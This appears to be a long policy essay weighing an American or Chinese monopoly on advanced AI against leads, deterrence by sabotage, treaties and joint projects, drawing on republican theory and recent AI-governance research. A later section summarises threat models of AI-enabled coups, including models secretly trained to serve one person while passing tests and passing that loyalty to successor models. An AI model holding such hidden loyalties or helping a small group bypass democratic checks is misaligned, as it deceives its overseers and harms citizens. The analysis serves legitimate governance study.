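Waltz quotes Kant's remark that a powerful neighbour may injure a weaker country merely by its condition, "prior to any action at all". Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic rather than the American party, have worked out why this might be so. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) holds that you are free in a choice only to the extent that nobody else has the power to interfere in it arbitrarily. Someone has that power if they can intentionally remove one of your options, penalise it or deceive you about it, without your permission or control, even if they never do.

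The traditional example is a slave with a kindly master. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that the slave was unfree "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". He told Persuasion, an online magazine, that for the Romans, having a "boss" made you unfree. A free person can look others in the eye without reason to fear or defer to them.

Pettit applies the same idea to whole peoples. A benevolent colonial government might give its subjects excellent laws and protect them well from one another. They would still be unfree, because the government would be acting out of goodwill and nothing would force it to continue. A people with full domestic control of its government can also be unfree if a foreign power can interfere with that government's decisions, because citizens do not really control a government that has to obey someone else.

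Suppose that the United States has a monopoly on advanced AI, and Brazilians elect a government that promises to tax foreign AI companies. Brazilian ministers would know what Washington could do to their banks, power stations and army, and would probably drop the tax without being threatened. Pettit suggests judging such cases by whether the representatives of different countries can talk straight to one another or whether some must adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant".

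Pettit admits that the world falls far short of this ideal. Small countries have always lived beside larger ones that could crush them. An AI monopoly still deserves special concern because domination comes in degrees. A large country that bullies a small one today risks sanctions, resistance, lost trade and perhaps war. A country with an AI monopoly would be very close to the extreme case that Pettit describes, in which the stronger party can interfere easily and without penalty, and nobody can stop it.

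The same point about degrees means the argument does not make the two monopolies identical. Foreigners would be somewhat less at Washington's mercy than at Beijing's, because they can at least argue their case in Washington. How a state treats the people it dominates also matters, just as a slave has every reason to prefer a kind master to a cruel one, despite being a slave under either.

Under Pettit's version of the argument, the CCP itself would have little to complain about. He thinks dominating a state is bad only because it is bad for the free people whose state it is, and the Chinese people do not control theirs. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges the view that only representative states may claim to be free from domination. Even if Pettit is right, an American monopoly would make Germans, Indians and Brazilians less free. Chinese citizens, who already cannot remove their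 own government, would also be dominated by the American one.

Some philosophers doubt that non-domination deserves such a central place. Niko Kolodny, who is sympathetic to the republican approach, challenged it in 2023, having earlier developed the related ideal of not being anyone's subordinate. But a country that had to defer to Washington or Beijing on every serious matter would also be subordinate, so opponents of monopoly do not need to settle this dispute.

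Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence may be incompatible with democratic institutions, drawing on Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's 2024 essay "Bounding Power". In the past, republicans succeeded by finding ways to limit despotic power. Superintelligence would give so much power that it is hard to believe any limits would work. If none did, the best remaining hope would be an enlightened despot, who would still be a master, however kindly. Americans outside the small group in control would then depend on its goodwill as much as everyone else.

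### A leader that ties its own hands

A supporter of American leadership can answer that power is not arbitrary if institutions restrain it, and that the United States has accepted such restraints before. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what states do when they win a major war and are suddenly much stronger than everyone else. They can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or build an order that they are willing to join. Building such an order requires convincing the weaker states that they will be neither dominated nor abandoned.

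Ikenberry thinks leading states have increasingly tried to build such orders since 1815. Between 1944 and 1951, at the height of its power, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods economic institutions and a security treaty with Japan. Weaker states accepted rules that favoured the United States, and in return the United States accepted some limits on its use of power. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. He compares the resulting order to a constitution because it can "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election under a good constitution knows that it has not lost everything and may win next time, and weaker states in a well-built order can have a similar reassurance.

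Ikenberry argues that democracies can bind themselves to institutions more credibly than other states can, which directly supports the asymmetry claim. His argument also seemed to explain why few countries tried to balance against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. This had puzzled realists, because the United States was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), Ikenberry argued that realists had expected American alliances to weaken because they underestimated how far institutions and American restraint held those alliances together.

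Waltz instead argued that balancing was slow because no other great power was strong enough to manage it quickly, and that NATO survived because the United States wanted it to. He thought strong states "bend or break laws when they choose to". When the Bretton Woods system stopped serving American interests in 1971, President Nixon overturned it.

The past two years have severely tested Ikenberry's theory. The United States has withdrawn from UN bodies and from climate and human-rights agreements, and in 2025 it dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) predicts that this will produce a fragmented world of regional orders with weaker global institutions. Stephen Walt, a realist, calls the United States under Trump a "predatory hegemon". According to Observatorio Global's summary in *How Trump Wields American Power*, he thinks the country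 is extracting short-term gains while damaging its own credibility.

Ikenberry largely agrees about what is happening. In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, he described the administration as "actively trying to dismantle the system". But he pointed out that the United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, and that countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia have their own reasons to keep the institutions running. *Don’t Give Up on Global Order*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, argues that the order is not dead and that treating it as dead could help kill it. Ikenberry wants Congress to restore trust by limiting what a president can do by executive order and recovering its own role in tariffs and security. Even then, other countries would know that a similar president could return.

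Ikenberry still considers China a poor candidate for leadership, because Xi has put the regime's survival ahead of the rule of law and an independent judiciary. So the asymmetry between the two countries remains. But one president has fairly easily hollowed out the institutions that were supposed to bind the United States, at a time when other countries could still resist.

The argument from self-restraint therefore supports a lead, not a monopoly. A leader has good reason to bind itself because it needs other countries' cooperation and wants an order that will still serve it when it is weaker. Ikenberry argues that a wider gap in power makes this bargain easier to strike, but a monopoly could remove both reasons for it. A state with a monopoly would not need anyone's cooperation, and if AI made its position permanent, it would never expect to be weaker. It could still sign treaties and might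 even keep them, but nobody could punish it for breaking them. If it gave other countries a veto over how it used its AI, it would no longer have a monopoly.

### The Manhattan Trap

Both objections so far concern life after somebody has won. Katzke and Futerman argue that trying to win is itself dangerous, and they do so using only the assumptions of people who favour a race. They take no position on whether those assumptions are true. Their main argument runs as follows:

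1. The United States should race to superintelligence because the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence must arrive as a sudden leap that others cannot match in time, and it must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
3. Chinese leaders who understand this would see that an American project threatened their ability to retaliate, and with it their country's survival.
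4. Once the project succeeded, they could no longer resist. If they were going to stop it, they would have to do so beforehand.
5. They might therefore decide that attacking American data centres and chip factories was less dangerous than waiting.

Chinese planners might limit the attack to cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear strike, and hope that the United States would limit its response too. Katzke and Futerman think these lesser options make an attack more likely. They cite a war game about an AI race, run by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the expectation that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence.

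Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- Chinese leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no one to beat.
- The United States might hide how close it was. But other governments can watch its energy use, its construction sites, its supply chains and its best researchers.
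- Chinese leaders might think that they had a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. But this requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The last of these creates a problem for Anthropic and Aschenbrenner, who want a lead of a year or two so that American laboratories have time to be careful. A lead that long would also end China's hope of catching up, which is one of its reasons not to attack. The present gap of a few months leaves less time for safety testing but makes war less likely.

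Better security has a similar drawback. If it keeps Chinese spies from stealing the project's models, China has more reason to use force. If it fails, the United States will have paid for China's superintelligence as well as its own. Moving the project to a few heavily guarded sites would make theft harder, but an attacker would then need to hit fewer targets.

The fifth step is the weakest. Chinese leaders would have to be confident that superintelligence was both near and decisive before they risked war with a nuclear power, and they might not be confident of either until it was too late. The Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project rather than attacking it, though it was a wartime ally at the time. The United States could also threaten severe retaliation for any strike on its data centres, and Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking a full nuclear response would be as bad for China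 as losing the race. Their argument shows that anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should take the possibility of a Chinese attack very seriously, though it does not show that China would attack.

The rest of the argument depends on the first step. If AI improves gradually and other countries can keep roughly level, no country gains a decisive advantage or has to attack to stop another from gaining one. Katzke and Futerman say the United States can try to keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence, so the trap applies to seeking a monopoly but not to seeking an ordinary lead.

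### Whether the two sides could agree

Many supporters of racing accept that a race is dangerous but consider it unavoidable. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table compares the two, giving each outcome's value to the United States first and to China second. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The prisoner's dilemma changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 2 to an illustrative 12.

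| What the two states do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Only China races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the United States expects China to race, it should race too in both games, since racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. If it expects China to hold back, it should also hold back in the trust dilemma, where holding back scores 10 and racing scores 2, but it should race in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing scores 12 and holding back scores 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would therefore break an agreement to hold back, even if it were certain that the other would keep it, unless somebody could punish cheating. In the trust dilemma, an agreement lasts as long as each side is confident enough that the other will keep it.

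The disagreement is about how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman give this a low value because the winner would have risked war, might lose control of its AI and might suffer the collapse of its own political system. An American official who thought those risks small, and who believed that an American monopoly would be good for the world, would put the value above 10. The official would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and Chinese leaders who knew this would have no reason to hold back. A strong belief in the benefits of American supremacy can prevent an agreement even if China would have kept its side.

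Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. With the trust-dilemma numbers, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections under an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

But that figure depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. In the table, this is only one point worse than a race between both states, although Katzke and Futerman also say that being at a rival's mercy is a worst-case outcome. If it is worth −100 instead of 0, the United States needs to be about 93 per cent sure that China will hold back before it does so itself. They also give an example in which the United States has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent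 chance of an equally terrible outcome if it waits, because China may build it. They conclude that the United States would build. On those numbers, it would wait only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build.

Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race between the two states would be almost as bad as being left behind, since it might end in war or in AI that nobody controls. If so, racing offers little protection, and the required confidence falls again. An agreement is therefore easier to reach when governments fear the race itself more than they fear losing it.

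The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this probably rules out a treaty on AI in general, which armies and businesses use in similar forms. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because no economy depends on it yet. They concede that such a project would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. AI companies also increasingly use their commercial models to build the next ones, so inspectors might find it hard to distinguish work on an ordinary product from a superintelligence project.

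### One leader who keeps order

A supporter of American monopoly can also reply that a world with a single leader may be more peaceful than a world of rivals. Realists have said something similar about Europe. Waltz cites Robert Art's argument that without NATO and American troops, European states would start competing with one another for security, and he quotes a European diplomat who could accept American leadership of Europe but not leadership by another European country. *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan*, describes the United States as providing its partners with "services" such as security and open markets. West Germany and Japan, once enemies of the United States, became its partners and two of the world's largest economies.

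This is the only reply that really supports a monopoly. Trust between democracies and self-restraint through institutions both depend on other countries being able to respond if the leader misuses its power, whereas a single leader keeps order because other countries can't respond. It could prevent wars between smaller states and stop anyone else from building dangerous AI, which a balance of power cannot guarantee. Someone terrified of an uncontrolled race might accept a great deal of domination to prevent one.

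The evidence for this view, however, comes from periods when the United States led but still needed other countries. During the Cold War the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, which needed its allies' bases, money and votes. Western Europeans also accepted American leadership partly because the United States was far away, but distance would offer little protection against a state that could disable their infrastructure or send drones anywhere. Their experience is much better evidence of how a strong leader treats countries it needs than of how it would treat countries it did not need.

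The reply also addresses only the peace that would follow once the United States had won. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the danger of war is greatest just before that. A supporter of monopoly would therefore have to show that the peace would be good enough to justify the risk of war before it.

Republican theorists can accept some kinds of single power. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, argues that a balance between states cannot secure freedom from domination, and that people should work towards a global state designed to do so. Such a state would have to answer to everyone it governed, whereas an American monopoly would govern billions of people who could not vote in American elections.

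## The case for a lead without a monopoly

The middle position is to prefer an American lead but refuse anyone a monopoly. One basis for it is a list in Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ranks those who might use AI to seize power "in order of severity". The CCP comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including Amodei's own.

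Amodei ranks those who might abuse AI power by their access to AI, the political power they already have and their history of repression. He puts China first because it is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI to watch the Uyghurs. He puts democracies next because AI tools "require so few people to operate" that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which fights disease but sometimes attacks the body it protects.

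If Amodei ranked actors by access to AI alone, the United States would come above China. He puts the CCP first because of how it governs and what it has done, so the order depends on American safeguards continuing to work. He notes that such safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. If they eroded far enough in the United States, his criteria could put it first.

He therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy under close scrutiny, because they have legitimate uses. He would also treat some of the worst abuses as crimes against humanity, whichever government committed them.

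Amodei fears that self-improving AI could give the leader a "runaway advantage", but he concludes only that an authoritarian country must not get it first, not that every country should be denied a monopoly. He wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "predominance", so that it could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. The middle position has a drawback because, as Amodei points out, a balance of power could split the world into spheres like those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where no state can conquer the others but each represses its own people.

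### Whether anyone could get a monopoly

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a lead in AI models would quickly change the balance of power. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, responds to Anthropic's 2028 paper, which said that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to spread through economies and armies. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over several decades, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics rather than by producing spectacular weapons.

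Ding also rejects Anthropic's assumption that China would pull ahead in using AI if its models were nearly as good as American ones. China has large cloud-computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He thinks Anthropic's two scenarios leave out most possible outcomes. American and Chinese AI are not fully separate, since the American start-up Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. China could keep pace in AI without authoritarian rule spreading, just as the internet spread without making China, Russia or Iran democratic.

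Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre argue that there are several contests, and that a country could win one and lose the others. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five:

- building the best models
- getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- getting it into the economy
- supplying the world's AI infrastructure
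- avoiding a race to the bottom on safety

They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first and a much weaker position in the others. For example, China installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers cheap, subsidised AI systems to developing countries that American investors neglect.

Kahl took this further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026). He predicts an "asymmetric" bipolar world, with American companies ahead in the best models and computing power, and Chinese companies ahead in spreading cheaper models and putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl thought this outcome more likely after President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers.

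Kahl and Mitre believe that China's policy of "civil-military fusion" gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons. But Ding compared how efficiently the two countries share technologies, facilities and staff between industry and the military, and found China well behind. His view has more evidence, and it weakens the case for a long American lead, because if the United States is better at using AI, it can be secure with models only slightly better than China's.

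In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson make the simpler objection that the race has no finish line. To win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it afterwards, or threaten it with annihilation. They think politicians who want this should say so.

They also argue that the leader's discoveries leak. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about its methods. But the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, because they depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write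 down. Frontier AI runs on chips made with those machines, so the American advantage in computing power could last much longer than a lead in ideas.

Ding offers evidence that a leader is slow to turn better technology into power, and Arbel and Tokson offer evidence that rivals can copy it quickly. If both are right, a rival will usually catch up before the leader can use its advantage to dominate anyone. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is "worth having", much like a lead in any other important industry.

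### AI that does AI research

Unlike electricity, which people had to redesign factories to use, AI might do much of the work of adapting companies and armies to itself. It might also do the research that produces better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". They accept that the United States and China may be only months apart, but argue that the first country to start a recursion could leap to superintelligence and leave the other far behind. Earlier technologies would then be a poor guide, because none of them could improve itself.

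Ding briefly acknowledges that AI could improve very rapidly, but answers with an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around directing and monitoring it. Ding expects such changes to take far longer across a whole economy or army. One reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book replied that Ding was still dismissing the possibility of very rapid improvement.

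Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that AI systems were becoming more capable of doing AI research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November, reported that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An AI laboratory can also reorganise itself much faster than an army, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow AI research.

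These figures do not show that automated research makes a lead grow without limit. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns as hardware, industrial capacity and electricity increasingly limit progress. They also expect rivals to catch up once their own AI can improve itself. So far, the best openly available Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones. But automated research is very recent. If AI comes to do most AI research, the American advantage in chips will also be an advantage in researchers, and it could widen the gap in models much faster than it has so far.

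Superintelligence could also merge Kahl's separate contests, because a country that had it could design better robots, factories and weapons, and so catch up where it was behind. The country would still need time to build them. A monopoly is therefore possible but not certain, and people who oppose one need some way to prevent it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states prevent a monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that might produce one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds. A worried state would start with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.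 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's.

Katzke and Futerman regard the temptation to attack a leading project as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the temptation exists and want to make it more predictable. Under their proposal, the United States and China would discuss which activities they could not tolerate, above all an intelligence recursion, and would signal alarm gradually before doing anything drastic. They reject the charge that such threats are aggressive, because they see the attempt to gain total dominance as the threat to others.

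The United States could keep an ordinary lead under MAIM, but it would have to remain vulnerable to sabotage. It would need to let China see roughly what its laboratories were doing, and avoid protecting them so heavily that China thought it was preparing a bid for dominance. This is a lot to ask of the leading state, because weak security also makes its models easier to steal, so it would be risking some of its lead to reassure its rival.

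MAIM's main weakness is that rivals may not see a breakthrough in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips and let China gain a monopoly. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though AI was already a priority for American intelligence.

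Estimates differ on how much warning there would be. The researcher David Abecassis has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. The red line is also hard to see from outside, because Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as fully autonomous research, and laboratories are approaching full autonomy gradually. A foreign intelligence service would have to work out when an American company's AI had stopped assisting researchers and started replacing them.

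Deterrence could also become more dangerous as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles and would have no milder way to express alarm. MAIM might give the two countries some time while both have vulnerable data centres, but it would be a bad permanent arrangement.

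### A verified limit on both countries

The United States and China could instead agree not to build superintelligence and check that the other was complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Its main rules concern the amount of calculation used to train a model:

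- Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 used about four times the maximum. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI but stop laboratories from training better models on anything like the present scale. It would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that states may also need to ban research that would undermine the inspections, such as work on spreading training over many sites.

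Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would prevent a monopoly more thoroughly than MAIM, but it would give up the lead that the middle position is meant to keep. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. In a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. In January Amodei doubted that anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, because the technology is so valuable and there is no way to enforce a deal.

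An agreement might also weaken with age. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower learns a lot from the leader's discoveries at first but has less to learn as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that had stopped. That gives the leader a year to detect cheating and respond.

But both countries continue to acquire chips during the pause, so a country that started cheating later could catch up faster. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year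 pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause would need much cheaper monitoring, or a limit on new chips as well as new models.

Gan also finds that an agreement is harder to maintain between equals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An American advantage in chips could therefore help a pause last. Chinese negotiators might understandably object to a treaty that worked best while their country remained behind.

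For other countries, the trouble with the treaty is who would run it. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China, which could later admit others. Its members could sanction countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. India, for example, would no longer have to fear one superpower gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, but two superpowers would decide together what AI it could build. India would have some protection as long as the two disagreed about other things and each wanted its support.

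### A joint project

Several governments could also build the most advanced AI together, so that none of them controlled it alone. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organisation Forethought, tentatively concludes that a joint project is the best option that governments might realistically accept. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

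Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and owned a global satellite communications system. Forethought prefers this model to the more common comparisons with the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, because it expects AGI, like satellites, to be used mainly for business rather than for war or pure science. A small group of mostly democratic countries would found the project and have votes in proportion to their investment.

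The United States would have to give other governments a real say over its most important technology. They would own part of the project and have legal rights over it, so unlike ordinary allies, they would keep some influence once the United States no longer needed their chips or machines. But an American government that physically controlled the data centres might ignore those rights. The other governments would therefore need some of the data centres on their own territory, or another way to stop the project.

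Forethought accepts that a joint project would be more centralised than regulated private companies, and that this could lead to abuses of power and less innovation. It would probably be easier to set up than a United Nations project and involve fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. Its main weakness is that it would be less likely than a UN project to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. A project of democracies would prevent an American monopoly by creating a shared one, and the difference might matter little to the Chinese government. Admitting China would address its fear of being shut out, but the members would have to trust one another with their secrets and agree on how to use the AI.

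### When a lead becomes a monopoly

These arrangements matter less if an ordinary lead does not grow into a monopoly. That depends on whether the leader's research widens the gap in capability faster than leakage closes it. In Gan's model, discoveries that spread from the leader close about 11 per cent of the gap each month. If the leader's research is faster than the follower's by a constant amount, the gap grows only until leakage offsets the difference. If the difference in speed keeps increasing, the gap can keep growing too.

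A lead can also become far more dangerous without getting any longer in months. Gan measures progress on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 but covers the second half of that distance in about three months. By Gan's equations, a rival that stays six months behind trails by 0.06 at the start and by 0.71 when the leader reaches 1, a gap about twelve times as large.

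This follows from Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as productive along the way. With the diminishing returns that Arbel and Tokson expect, the gap would grow much less. But anyone who wants a lead without a monopoly needs to watch what each country's AI can do, not just how many months separate the two countries.

A leader that saw itself pulling too far ahead could share its discoveries, or it could stop and let the follower catch up, which would take about a year in Gan's model. But it would have to do this just when a monopoly was within reach, and its rival would have no reason to rely on its goodwill. The leader would need to have agreed on a limit earlier, while the rival could still inspect its laboratories and had some means of stopping their work.

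## Whether American checks would survive control of advanced AI

If the United States got so far ahead that China could no longer enforce a limit on American AI, only Americans could enforce one. The asymmetry claim depends on their ability to do so. Voters can remove a president, judges can overrule one, Congress can withhold funding, and officers can disobey an illegal order. These checks work because a president needs other people's cooperation, and advanced AI could reduce that need.

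### How AI could replace the people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, a president who wanted to close Congress would have needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse, whereas an AI-controlled drone would refuse only if its developers had trained it to.

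If AI took over these jobs, the survival of American checks would depend largely on whom it obeyed. A government might procure military AI that obeyed the president in all circumstances, and describe this as ordinary respect for the chain of command. Someone inside an AI laboratory could also train a model to secretly serve one person while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them.

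Exclusive access would be dangerous even if nobody had tampered with the AI. The head of a laboratory, or a few officials, might control the only systems that were much better than people at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could set many thousands of copies to work on a takeover, and nobody else would have comparable systems to detect or resist the plan.

Nobody has yet tried to use AI to stage a coup, and AI cannot yet replace an army or a civil service. But power could also shift without a coup if a government automated one department at a time, with a good reason each time, until few people were left in a position to object. Citizens who relied on AI to understand politics might find the shift hard to notice.

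Control of advanced AI would change the United States more than China, because the United States has more checks on power to lose. An American president with an obedient automated army could act without other people's consent, as Xi Jinping already can to a large extent, so the difference between the two countries would shrink.

### One American project or several

In one version of the symmetry claim, the United States is much better governed than China today, but concentrating AI to beat China would undermine this advantage by removing some of the checks behind it. The argument applies most clearly to a national project like the one the Commission recommended in 2024. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares such a project with several competing ones and identifies three ways merging them would concentrate power.

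Competing AI laboratories monitor one another, and their engineers have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. If there were only one project, few outsiders would understand the technology well enough to find a secret loyalty in a model.

Competition also spreads the technology. Companies that compete for customers have to sell something close to their best AI, so newspapers, law firms, state governments and opposition parties can buy it. A single project could keep its best systems for itself without losing customers to a rival. The people who are supposed to check the government would then have much weaker AI than the government.

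A single project would also be closer to the White House. Because the president has limited time, Forethought expects the government to be more closely involved with one project than it could be with each of several. The project would gain the state's resources, but the project and the government would become somewhat less independent of each other.

Congress could try to prevent these problems by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, requiring the project to publish its risk assessments, and forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. But a later government could abandon these rules, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

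Supporters of a national project may still think a longer lead over China justifies the drawbacks, since pooling American chips would speed up the work. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might also find it hard to use the lead to slow down development.

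The effect on security is uncertain too. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would attract more determined attacks, and earlier. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to keep models from terrorists and minor states than from China, which would have the means to attack and an even stronger motive.

A better argument for a single project is that each independent laboratory is another chance for someone to build AI that nobody can control, and that competing laboratories may cut corners. People who most fear losing control of AI might accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk. Forethought replies that regulation could restrain companies without merging them, and that companies also compete to look safe. It considers the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but guesses that centralising would be bad because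 it would concentrate power.

The self-undermining argument is therefore quite strong against a national project, but much weaker against other ways of getting ahead. Export controls keep chips from China without putting American laboratories under one management. Someone who wants an American lead and accepts Forethought's reasoning can support the controls and oppose the project. But the government can command a laboratory without owning it, as the events of 2026 showed.

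### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 the Trump administration cut off Anthropic after the company refused to let the armed forces use its AI for two purposes. Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude and had no technical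 way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. These two uses would also most reduce a government's need for its citizens' cooperation.

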